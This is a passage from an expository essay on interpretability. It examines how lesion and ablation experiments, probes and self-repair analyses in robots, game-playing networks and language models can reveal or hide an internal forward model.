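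The ablation can therefore detect a forward model, at least when the experimenter measures its predictions directly. It is less clear whether the damage would show in behaviour, because Qiao and colleagues erased the directions from stored predictions and did not have an agent act on the results. In separate tests with nothing erased, the ordinary model still reached the goal in 88.4 per cent of TwoRoom trials, compared with 93.2 per cent for the improved model. Evidently, a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences and can replan after 25 steps can succeed with fairly poor predictions.

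### A position, a plan and a prediction

The designer of a world model decides which part makes the predictions, but no part of an agent trained only on reward is assigned that role. An experimenter looking for a forward model in such an agent may therefore ablate something else the agent needs, such as a state code, which records its current situation, or a plan, which records the actions it is going to take.

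Suppose a robot is at square 3 of a corridor and has to reach square 7. Its state code contains the number 3, its plan contains four steps to the right, and its forward model contains the rule that a step to the right adds 1. If either the state code or the forward model is missing, the robot can't work out a plan. Once it has a plan, it can lose both and still arrive. If it loses only the plan, it can work out a new one, and an observer would see at most a delay.

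The timing of a lesion therefore matters, and so does what changes the activity in the part that the experimenter cuts. With the robot still at square 3, the experimenter can change either the goal or the action under consideration:

| Part | Content | New goal | New action under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| State code | "At square 3" | Same | Same |
| Plan | "Right four times" | Changes | Same |
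| Forward model | "Right from 3 leads to 4" | Same | Changes |

### Agents that lose their memory

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, evolved a network to navigate mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent saw only the nine squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, Jin and Jia moved it back to the start but did not reset the activity of its 128 memory units, so it could use what it had learned about the maze. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes.

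To find the activity that mattered, the researchers turned each path into a small image and looked for combinations of units that varied with the path's shape. The correlation was above 0.8 for each of the ten best combinations. According to their introduction, disturbing these combinations halved the agent's success and doubled the length of its paths.

Jin and Jia's detailed results describe a different experiment from the one in their introduction. Untouched agents most often took about 250 steps to settle on a route. When Jin and Jia transplanted the activity that accompanied the best route into the agents, this fell to about 50. It stayed at about 50 when they kept only the selected combinations and randomised everything else, and returned to about 250 when they randomised the selected combinations and kept the rest. This is good evidence that the combinations contain the useful information.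 But randomising them only removed the benefit of the transplant. The agents were no slower than untouched ones, so the effect was much milder than the one described in the introduction.

Jin and Jia transplanted a memory of the maze, or of a route through it. They define a world model as a representation that predicts how the environment will change in response to the agent's actions, but these experiments never varied the action while holding the position fixed. The network also doesn't receive a copy of its last move, so it would have to work out the move from its earlier activity. This is possible if it always makes the move it scores highest.

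An experimenter could therefore test for a forward model by overriding one move in a part of the maze where neighbouring squares look alike. If the network has a forward model, its activity should then represent the square that its own choice would have led to, until the view shows that the agent is elsewhere.

In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a network of 3,609 units, labelled after fruit fly neurons, to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. The network succeeded in 19 of 21 test conditions, which covered seven kinds of ground at three speeds. When they reset every unit to zero before each new command, it failed in all 21, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. They conclude only that the controller depends on the state it carries from one command to the next.

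Even that may be too strong if it means that the controller needs information about the past. Each unit moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is its response to the current input and the other units, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.71. If $r_t$ stays at 1, an intact unit climbs to 1 and remains there. A unit that the experimenter resets before every step never gets beyond $\alpha$, so its signal is 29 to 85 per cent too weak, even if the past contains nothing useful. A better lesion would reset the units and then let them settle on the current input before the network issues its command.

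This robot's 82 inputs include an efference copy, the network's previous command to 15 joints. Guan and colleagues set it to zero only together with the other 67 inputs, which include the robot's tilt and joint positions. Replacing just the 15 numbers with a command from a different point in the stride would be a more specific and much more informative test.

Changing the robot's depth images had no effect on its commands at any of 252 recorded moments. The branch of the network that processes those images had been inactive throughout the walking tests, so this result doesn't show how a robot with a working depth sensor would use it.

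*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (Zou, Scott and colleagues, 2021) shows how little a drop in performance can reveal by itself. A simulated robot had to visit four rewards in a maze without revisiting any. Shuffling the weights between its recurrent units lowered its average score from 3.65 to 2.95, while shuffling any one sense had no significant effect. Zou and colleagues took this to mean that the network's internal dynamics were key to its performance. But shuffling the output weights, which only pass signals to the wheels, lowered the score to 2.84, so the score alone could not distinguish interference with the robot's memory from interference with its steering.

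Before the robot reached each of two junctions, each with two paths, the activity of Zou's network predicted which path it would take, with 77 per cent accuracy at one junction and 69 per cent at the other. This activity could reflect a plan or only the beginning of a turn.

A lesion can also remove something much simpler than a memory. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) describes a network that guides a metal loop along a curved wire. The experimenters removed the neurons of one layer a tenth at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's movements in one direction, whatever the camera image showed, which suggests that those neurons contributed a roughly constant push. Losing a forward model should have effects that vary with the state and the command, so experimenters should report how the damage varies as well as its average size.

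### Lesions combined with a test for prediction

In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) damaged agents and also tested whether their activity predicted the future. The agents had 40 steps to collect three resources on a small grid while avoiding threats and keeping their energy up. Some used ordinary recurrent networks, and others used spiking neurons, which build up charge and then fire. Hayes also gave the agents a trace, a fading record of what they had recently sensed.

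Stopping the spiking neurons from holding their charge between steps lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points on average. Blanking the sensor that shows when the agent is standing on a resource lowered it by 37, and erasing the trace, a record of the past, lowered it by 31. The sensor reports only the present, so the larger drop from blanking it is not evidence of memory or prediction.

The effects of combined lesions were also hard to interpret. Erasing the trace and resetting the network's state together lowered the success rate by only 24 points, less than erasing the trace alone. But the combination made the agents 24 points more likely to collect nothing, while erasing only the trace barely changed that likelihood. The success rate counted only runs in which the agent collected everything safely and with few wasted attempts, so it could not distinguish an agent that fell slightly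 short from one that collected nothing.

Hayes's probes give more direct evidence about prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.914 for whether the agent was currently low on energy, 0.602 for whether it would reach a resource within five steps, and 0.577 for whether it would hit a threat. Hayes concludes that the agents track broad conditions, such as running out of energy, but denies that they have exact world models.

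I would expect scores of about 0.6 even without a forward model. An agent that is near a resource and walking towards it will probably reach it soon, so a state code and some regularity in the agent's behaviour are enough to produce such scores. The trace of past cues alone was a better predictor of whether a run would eventually succeed (0.841) than the network's internal dynamics (0.760). A probe for a forward model would have to predict the results of different moves from the same square.

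### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward, without a separate world model. The network carries out three rounds of computation before each move.

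Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activity at each square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square or step onto the square. The predictions often formed a path from a box to a target. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which suggests that the network was still planning. In a network of the same type, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

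To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added the direction for the long route's first step at the start of that route. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random directions of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the agent, the probe's directions succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels and random ones in 4 to 32 per cent.

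The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied enormously from one set to the next. The agent had only two routes available, so anything that disrupts the short one may send it along the other. The real directions were much more reliable, so the agent seems to act on its plan, although this test added a new plan rather than removing the old one.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ablated channels in a network that has 96 of them, each a grid of activity covering the board. They identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. For instance, activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. At each step, they set the activity carried over in these channels to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same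 to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

This lesion removes a stored plan but leaves intact the connections that built it. The network can start planning again at every step, but it has only three rounds of computation each time. That may be why it could still solve some of the levels.

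Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the connections themselves. Let $P_u(s)$ be the activity at square $s$ in a channel for direction $u$, and let $\delta_u$ be one step in that direction. A push moves a box from $s$ to $s+\delta_u$, and in simplified form the connections extend the plan to the same square:

$$P_u(s+\delta_u) \leftarrow P_u(s+\delta_u) + w\,P_u(s)$$

Weaker connections pass the activity to channels for other directions, so the plan tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Another set of connections works backwards from the targets. Negative activity at walls and other obstacles stops the plan from passing through them.

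These connections fit the definition of a forward model well because the square they activate depends on both the box's current square and the direction of the push. A map would link each square to all its neighbours, regardless of the push the agent was considering. Taufeeque and colleagues call the connections part of a learned transition model, and found similar ones in four other networks trained from different random seeds. This is better evidence for a forward model than any of the memory lesions, but it comes from reading the weights rather than from ablation.

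They did alter the weights in one experiment. Strengthening the connections by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. This suggests that the connections extend plans, but a network might need stronger connections on a large board whatever they compute. A more specific test would be to make the "right" connections activate a square two steps away instead of one. The plans should then have gaps, but the agent should still be able to follow a complete plan that the experimenter writes in directly.

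### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally searches through many future positions. Its policy network can also choose a move in a single pass, without search, and plays very well that way. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network looks ahead to future moves internally. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

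The network has separate activity for each square of the board, which made it possible to disturb one square at a time. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that affected the best move. They then copied the activity at one square from the changed position into a run on the original. The square that mattered unusually often was the one where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one of the middle layers, disturbing it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. (They left out the square that they had changed and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.)

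They also found that one attention head often carries this information from the later move's square to the first move's square, through a single one of its 4,096 attention weights. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Zero is a fairly safe replacement value here because attention weights are often close to zero. In the puzzles with smaller effects, other heads may have carried the same information or compensated for the loss.

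This shows that the network plans, in the sense that it represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. It is less clear whether the network predicts the position between the two moves. It could have learned that a certain kind of sacrifice goes with a certain kind of checkmate. The square of the opponent's reply was not unusually important in the same way, although a move-by-move simulation would presumably need it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

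Other attention heads come closer to a forward model. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They propose that the network uses these heads to compute which moves a piece could make from a square it hasn't reached yet, and they tested this by cutting the connections that lead out of that square in the heads for the relevant piece. An experimenter could test whether the network predicts positions by replacing its candidate first move with another and checking whether the expected reply and the move after it change accordingly.

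*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. This is harder to explain as recall of a single familiar sequence, although a network could recall several.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. Since the final output no longer favours the correct move, the tests measured whether disturbing look-ahead reduced the small probability that the move still had. The paper concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, an experimenter who recorded only the network's chosen move could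 ablate a working look-ahead mechanism and see no change.

### A planned rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a plan in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit", the word that line would end with. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green" instead, the line ended with "green".

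The model must have stored a word in advance and chosen earlier words to lead up to it. Inserting "green" is a useful control, because general damage to the model would not make it end its line with a word the researchers chose. But this behavior doesn't require a forward model. The sound of "grab it" is enough to suggest "rabbit", and the model could then choose each new word from the target and the text so far, without predicting what the text would look like after each possible word.

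Ordinary writing is poorly suited to finding a forward model, because the result of writing a word is just the same text with that word added. A language model that operates a computer has more to predict. If it is about to delete a file and then list the folder's contents, an experimenter could replace the delete command with a harmless one, both in the model's context and on the computer. The activity that represents the expected list should then change to represent one that includes the file, before the computer returns any output.

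### When the probe could be the forward model

OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter network that learned to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions by imitating recorded demonstrations. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes on its internal activity to predict how its encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. In one group of tasks, the best probes explained 18 per cent of the variation one step ahead and 67 per cent 30 steps ahead. They outperformed probes that received only the current image encoding at every interval and in every group of tasks. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model.

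This comparison doesn't support that conclusion. OpenVLA's activity must contain information about the arm's next movement, but the image encoding may not. A probe that receives both the activity and the image encoding can learn how the movement will change the image, and the forward model would then be in the probe. Twelve of the 16 best probes, one for each interval and group of tasks, received both. A fairer comparison would give the other probes the image encoding and the command that OpenVLA issued.

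Molinari and colleagues could not test whether OpenVLA uses the information, because they had averaged its activity over all parts of the image, which ruled out interventions. A natural next step would be to delete the directions that the probes use. But those directions may also carry the command itself, in which case the arm would fail for a reason unrelated to prediction. To avoid this, the experimenter could send the original command to the arm and look for errors in the commands that follow.

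## When other parts compensate for the one removed

An agent may use a predictor and still behave normally without it, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. Normal behavior after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the agent made no use of a predictor, just as an arm's failure doesn't show that it lost one. Researchers call this compensation self-repair when the contributions of the remaining components change after an ablation and partly preserve the output. Self-repair needs no retraining and can happen within a single run of the network.

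### Eleven heads that finish a sentence

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" task. In the version used here, the sentence names John twice and should end with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced most of the behaviour to 26 of them. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Three "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When an experimenter removes these three, eight "backup name movers" take over the copying.

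Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used the margin between the two names in the model's output to measure how well the backups compensate. The intact model's average margin was 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". Removing the three primary heads lowered the margin by only 0.28, so "Mary" was still about 10 times as likely. Removing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30. But removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head separately (0.67).

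The backup heads account for only about half of the compensation. In the intact model, the primary heads directly added 2.52 to the margin and the backups added 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the primary heads were removed, the backups added 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and the other heads added 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Some of those other heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give, and they probably did so less once the primary heads were no longer raising it.

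### Two predictors and no visible failure

Suppose that the agent with the optomotor reflex has two forward models, A and B, and that either is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be their strengths, from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). When the agent commands a turn of 10, the combined prediction is

$$p = 10\,(a + b - ab)$$

The agent has two forward models, A and B. If at least one is intact, the prediction is 10 and the agent turns at 10. If both are cut, it turns at 2. Cutting only A or only B changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested one part at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent had no forward model.

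The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this mistake. It divides a joint result among the contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the performance with only the components in $S$ present, the value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

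Prediction adds 8 to the agent's turning rate. A contributes all 8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 4, half the total. The same is true of B.

This is a fair division of the credit, but it says little about how the two parts work together. Each would also get half if each supplied half the prediction, $p = 5(a+b)$, or if both were indispensable, $p = 10ab$:

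| Arrangement | Intact | A cut | B cut | Both cut | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Each supplies half | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Comparing the damage from the joint cut with the sum of the separate damages is more informative. The joint damage is 8 in every row, while the separate damages add up to 0, 8 and 16. In GPT-2 small, the joint damage exceeded the sum by 0.63, a clear sign of redundancy.

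Computing the exact Shapley value also takes far too much computation for most networks, because $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds in total to remove each of the 144 heads in turn and run the model on 48 prompts each time. At that speed, testing all 10,296 pairs of heads would take three and a half minutes, but testing every subset of 40 heads would take about 700 years.

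Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) needs much less computation because it averages a component's effect over a sample of the possible sets of other components rather than all of them. But the components are added in random order, so on average about half of the others are still missing when a given one is added. A network with that much damage may not perform the task at all, so many of the samples could reveal little about how the intact network works.

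### Searching for backups after the first cut

Gong and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, starts from a set of components $S$ that the experimenter already suspects. It compares how much each other component $u$ matters with $S$ present and with $S$ removed:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw scores for every possible next word, and the subscript lists what the experimenter has removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in those scores as the variance of the change across words, weighted by the probability the intact model gave each word and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it counts as no change.

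In the two-predictor agent, the experimenter must cut A before B's role can be detected. While A is intact, removing B has no effect, and neither does slightly strengthening or weakening it, because the prediction changes with $b$ at a rate of $10(1-a)$, which is zero. Removing or adjusting an irrelevant part that is just as active as B but connected to nothing also has no effect. A score based only on a part's own activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone therefore cannot distinguish the two, as Gong and colleagues prove with a similar construction. After the experimenter cuts A, removing B slows the turn from 10 to 2, while removing the irrelevant part still has no effect.

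In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where chance is 0.5). The best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring the heads only after removing the primary heads gave 0.758, so comparing the heads before and after the removal matters. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, recovery fell to about 0.40.

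These results are impressive but leave some doubt. The eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included about six. Measuring how closely each head's activity rises and falls with that of the primary heads in the intact model is much simpler, and it reached 0.93. That result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only information about each part by itself and assumes a completely dormant backup, whereas the real backups were already contributing 0.57 to the margin.

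A second experiment provides better evidence that the method finds heads that compensate for the removal. Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding the known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread.

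### Does anything switch on?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described self-repair in roughly the way the word "backup" suggests, with one component taking over when another fails. They studied a language model with seven billion parameters as it completed factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer.

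McGrath and colleagues distinguished a layer's direct effect on the output from its total effect, which also includes the responses of all later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so it understated these layers' contributions. The result was more surprising because the developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for why a network had developed backups.

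Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and sometimes overcorrected. They traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the network's activity to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the total activity by a tenth, normalisation makes what remains about 11 per cent larger. They traced another part to a few neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. They doubted that any single mechanism explained the whole effect.

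Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that no backup mechanism switches on after a lesion. In their view, the components that seem to respond were already responding to the removed signal before the lesion. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the signal present with the signal removed, so they varied the signal's strength.

They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact that made it true or false. If a core neuron's activity is $a$ for the statement and $a'$ for its opposite, a dose of $\lambda$ sets it to

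$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 8 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Setting it to 5 is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.67 for the true statement, which signals falsehood more strongly than the false statement itself does. For the false statement, it is a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it.

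Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

One neuron in the Mistral model has an own value of about −0.4 and a gain of about −0.4. It lowers the margin of the correct verdict by 0.8 in the intact model and by 0.4 at a dose of 0. In an ordinary ablation, this difference would look like 0.4 of repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight.

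They report that 68 of the 81 later components they tested follow the law, and that 52 of those 68 are counterweights. This overstates the result a little, because they counted any component whose gain was reliably different from zero, even if its response wasn't linear. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation depending on the model. But interpolating linearly between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the responses have some real curvature. Most responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

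More importantly, a straight line doesn't rule out a backup. In the two-predictor agent, B adds $8 - 8a$ to the turning rate when A has strength $a$. This fits the law exactly, with an own value of 8, a gain of −8 and a contribution of zero in the intact agent. A straight line does rule out a threshold, where B would do nothing until A became weak enough. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components could still behave like that.

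Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the backups respond gradually. When the team weakened the primary heads by 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, the size of the backups' output grew almost linearly, by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 per cent.

However, the two groups disagree about individual heads. Gong and colleagues use one head in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same head and found a gain of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. This could be because Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero and measured a direct contribution, whereas Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of those heads and measured a total effect.

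Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten later heads they tested in this task followed the law, all with negative gains. The largest gain by far, −0.89, was in a head that suppresses the name the model is about to give. "Released opposition" describes that head well but is a poor description of the backups, which together were already contributing to the correct answer in the intact model. Their negative gains probably mean that they contribute more as the primary signal weakens.

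### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these mechanisms in six models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data. Their paper, from November 2026, uses the same name-completion task. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the difference between the lost contribution $D$ and the actual drop in the margin $H$ into three parts:

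$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$R$ is suppression that eases off, $B$ is the change in all the other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up the entire loss and ended slightly above its original margin. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38. In a separate test on new prompts, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8. The table gives the results for three of the models, with $B$ divided between attention heads and other layers:

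| Parameters | Removed | Suppression released | Other attention heads | Other layers and normalisation | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The decline with size was abrupt. The three smallest models all repaired more than they had lost, while the three largest repaired between 32 and 46 per cent of their loss. Gupta and colleagues tested one trained copy of each size on one task, so the size at which repair dropped may not hold for other copies or tasks.

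The first two rows are hard to explain by weaker suppression alone. In the smallest model, compensation came mostly from weaker suppression, while in the model with a billion parameters it came entirely from other heads. Gupta and colleagues also withheld the removed heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it available everywhere else. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed. Backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the network, and suppressing heads to the loss of the signal itself.

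Even the largest model had backup heads. Holding 34 of its responding heads at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30, although the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.07. The changes in different heads may have partly cancelled out. An experimenter who only added up those changes would have missed most of the compensation.

### When cutting a suspected predictor changes nothing

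If cutting a suspected forward model causes no failure, the experimenter should first use a more sensitive measure than success. GPT-2 small would still usually have chosen "Mary" after losing its three main name movers, and only the margin showed a loss. For an agent, the equivalent measure is the turning rate throughout each turn, not whether it reached the goal. An improvement after the cut doesn't show that the part was harmful, since the model with a billion parameters improved when it lost heads that had been helping it.

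The experimenter can then stop the other parts from responding to the cut. In a simulator, this means recording one time step of the intact agent, returning to the same starting state, and repeating the step with the suspected predictor cut and the other candidate parts held at their recorded values. The comparison should cover only a step or so, because the states of the two runs diverge after that. If the agent now fails, the predictor was contributing and another part had compensated for its loss.

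Holding the backup at its recorded value exposes it only if its output would otherwise change after the cut. Suppose instead that A and B both always predict a turn of 10 and the network uses the larger prediction. Cutting A while holding B at its recorded value of 10 then leaves the turn unchanged, so the experimenter still sees no effect. Only cutting both will reveal them, and Gong and colleagues' search can find B once A is gone.

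That search measures the size of a change but ignores its direction, which could be misleading in this agent. Suppose B is inactive until A is cut and then predicts only half the turn, so the agent turns at 6. Also removing B slows it to 2, while removing the optomotor reflex instead speeds it up to 10. Both removals change the speed by 4, and neither had any effect in the intact agent, so B and the reflex would get the same score. The direction shows which is the backup, because removing a backup makes the behaviour worse.

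A part that restores the turn isn't necessarily a predictor, since a part that strengthened the command would also restore it. In animals, it may not even be clear which pathway is compensating, as with the ability monkeys retained when Sommer and Wurtz silenced their thalamus.

The search also fails if the agent has three interchangeable predictors, A, B and C. After the experimenter cuts A, removing either B or C alone has no effect because the other remains. The experimenter could instead hold the agent's state fixed, vary the command, and find every part between the command and the visual side of the network whose activity changes with the command. Cutting all of these parts at once should slow the turn if they include the predictors and the command still reaches the motors. The usual controls for the size of the cut and for damage to the reflex are especially important when the cut is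 this large.

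## When a failure does not identify a function

Compensation can hide a predictor that an agent uses. An experimenter can also make the reverse mistake by crediting the missing part with a function it never had when an agent fails after a lesion.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

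Removal had no effect for 1,565 of the processor's transistors, stopped all three games for another 1,560, and stopped one or two games for the remaining 385. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit, such as an adder for binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that circuit in order to start. A transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong is therefore not specific to that game, though someone who knew nothing about processors might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Testing three different games could lead to quite different labels for the same transistors.

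The harmless removals are hard to interpret too. A game that started and then kept the wrong score would have counted as unharmed.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. This is good advice for work on agents. Many different lesions can ruin a whole journey to a lamp because it involves vision, steering and much else, while a single commanded turn from a fixed starting state involves far less.

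### One number that can ruin a language model

The same thing happens in artificial networks. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero. The model began to write gibberish, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent.

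Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. This change does not show that the weight stores knowledge about opposites, or that it predicts the next word.

The super weight actually seems to help direct attention to the first word. Each attention head in a transformer has to divide a fixed total of attention among the words so far, even if none of them is relevant. Many heads put most of it on the first word, whatever that word is, which researchers call an attention sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in Llama-2-7B to neuron 7890, in an early layer. The first word has no earlier words to average with, so its activity is unusually variable, and this neuron responds strongly to it. The neuron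 sends its output mainly into a few dimensions of the model's activity, including dimension 2533, and the next layer's heads then attend to the first word. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model is the connection from neuron 7890 to dimension 2533.

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these huge activations do not form in models that have bias parameters to do the same job. The super weight therefore seems to be largely a learned substitute for a missing constant bias. Yu and colleagues recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy when they restored the huge activation without the weight, so the weight probably does something else as well.

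The activation keeps the same size and position regardless of the prompt, whereas a forward model's output has to vary with the state and the command. Checking whether a part's activity varies this way is therefore a good first test before calling the part a predictor.

General collapse is poor evidence of what the removed part did, because many different losses can cause it. Suppose that removing a robot's forward model would make it fall nine times out of ten, while removing a part that only keeps its activity in a workable range would make it fall every time. A fall would then be slightly better evidence for the second explanation. Collapse also hides more informative failures, because once the robot has fallen, we can't observe whether it would have turned at 2 or at 10.

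A correct numerical forecast is much stronger evidence. Suppose the experimenter forecasts that the agent will turn at a rate of 2 after the cut, while general damage could produce any rate from 0 to 10 with equal probability. A measured rate between 1.5 and 2.5 is then about ten times as likely if the forecast is right as it is under general damage. If the experimenter also correctly forecasts a rate of 6 with the signal at half strength, general damage becomes a poor explanation. Under the premises of the lesion inference, other mechanisms that lead to the same forecasts remain possible.

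### Collapse that looks selective

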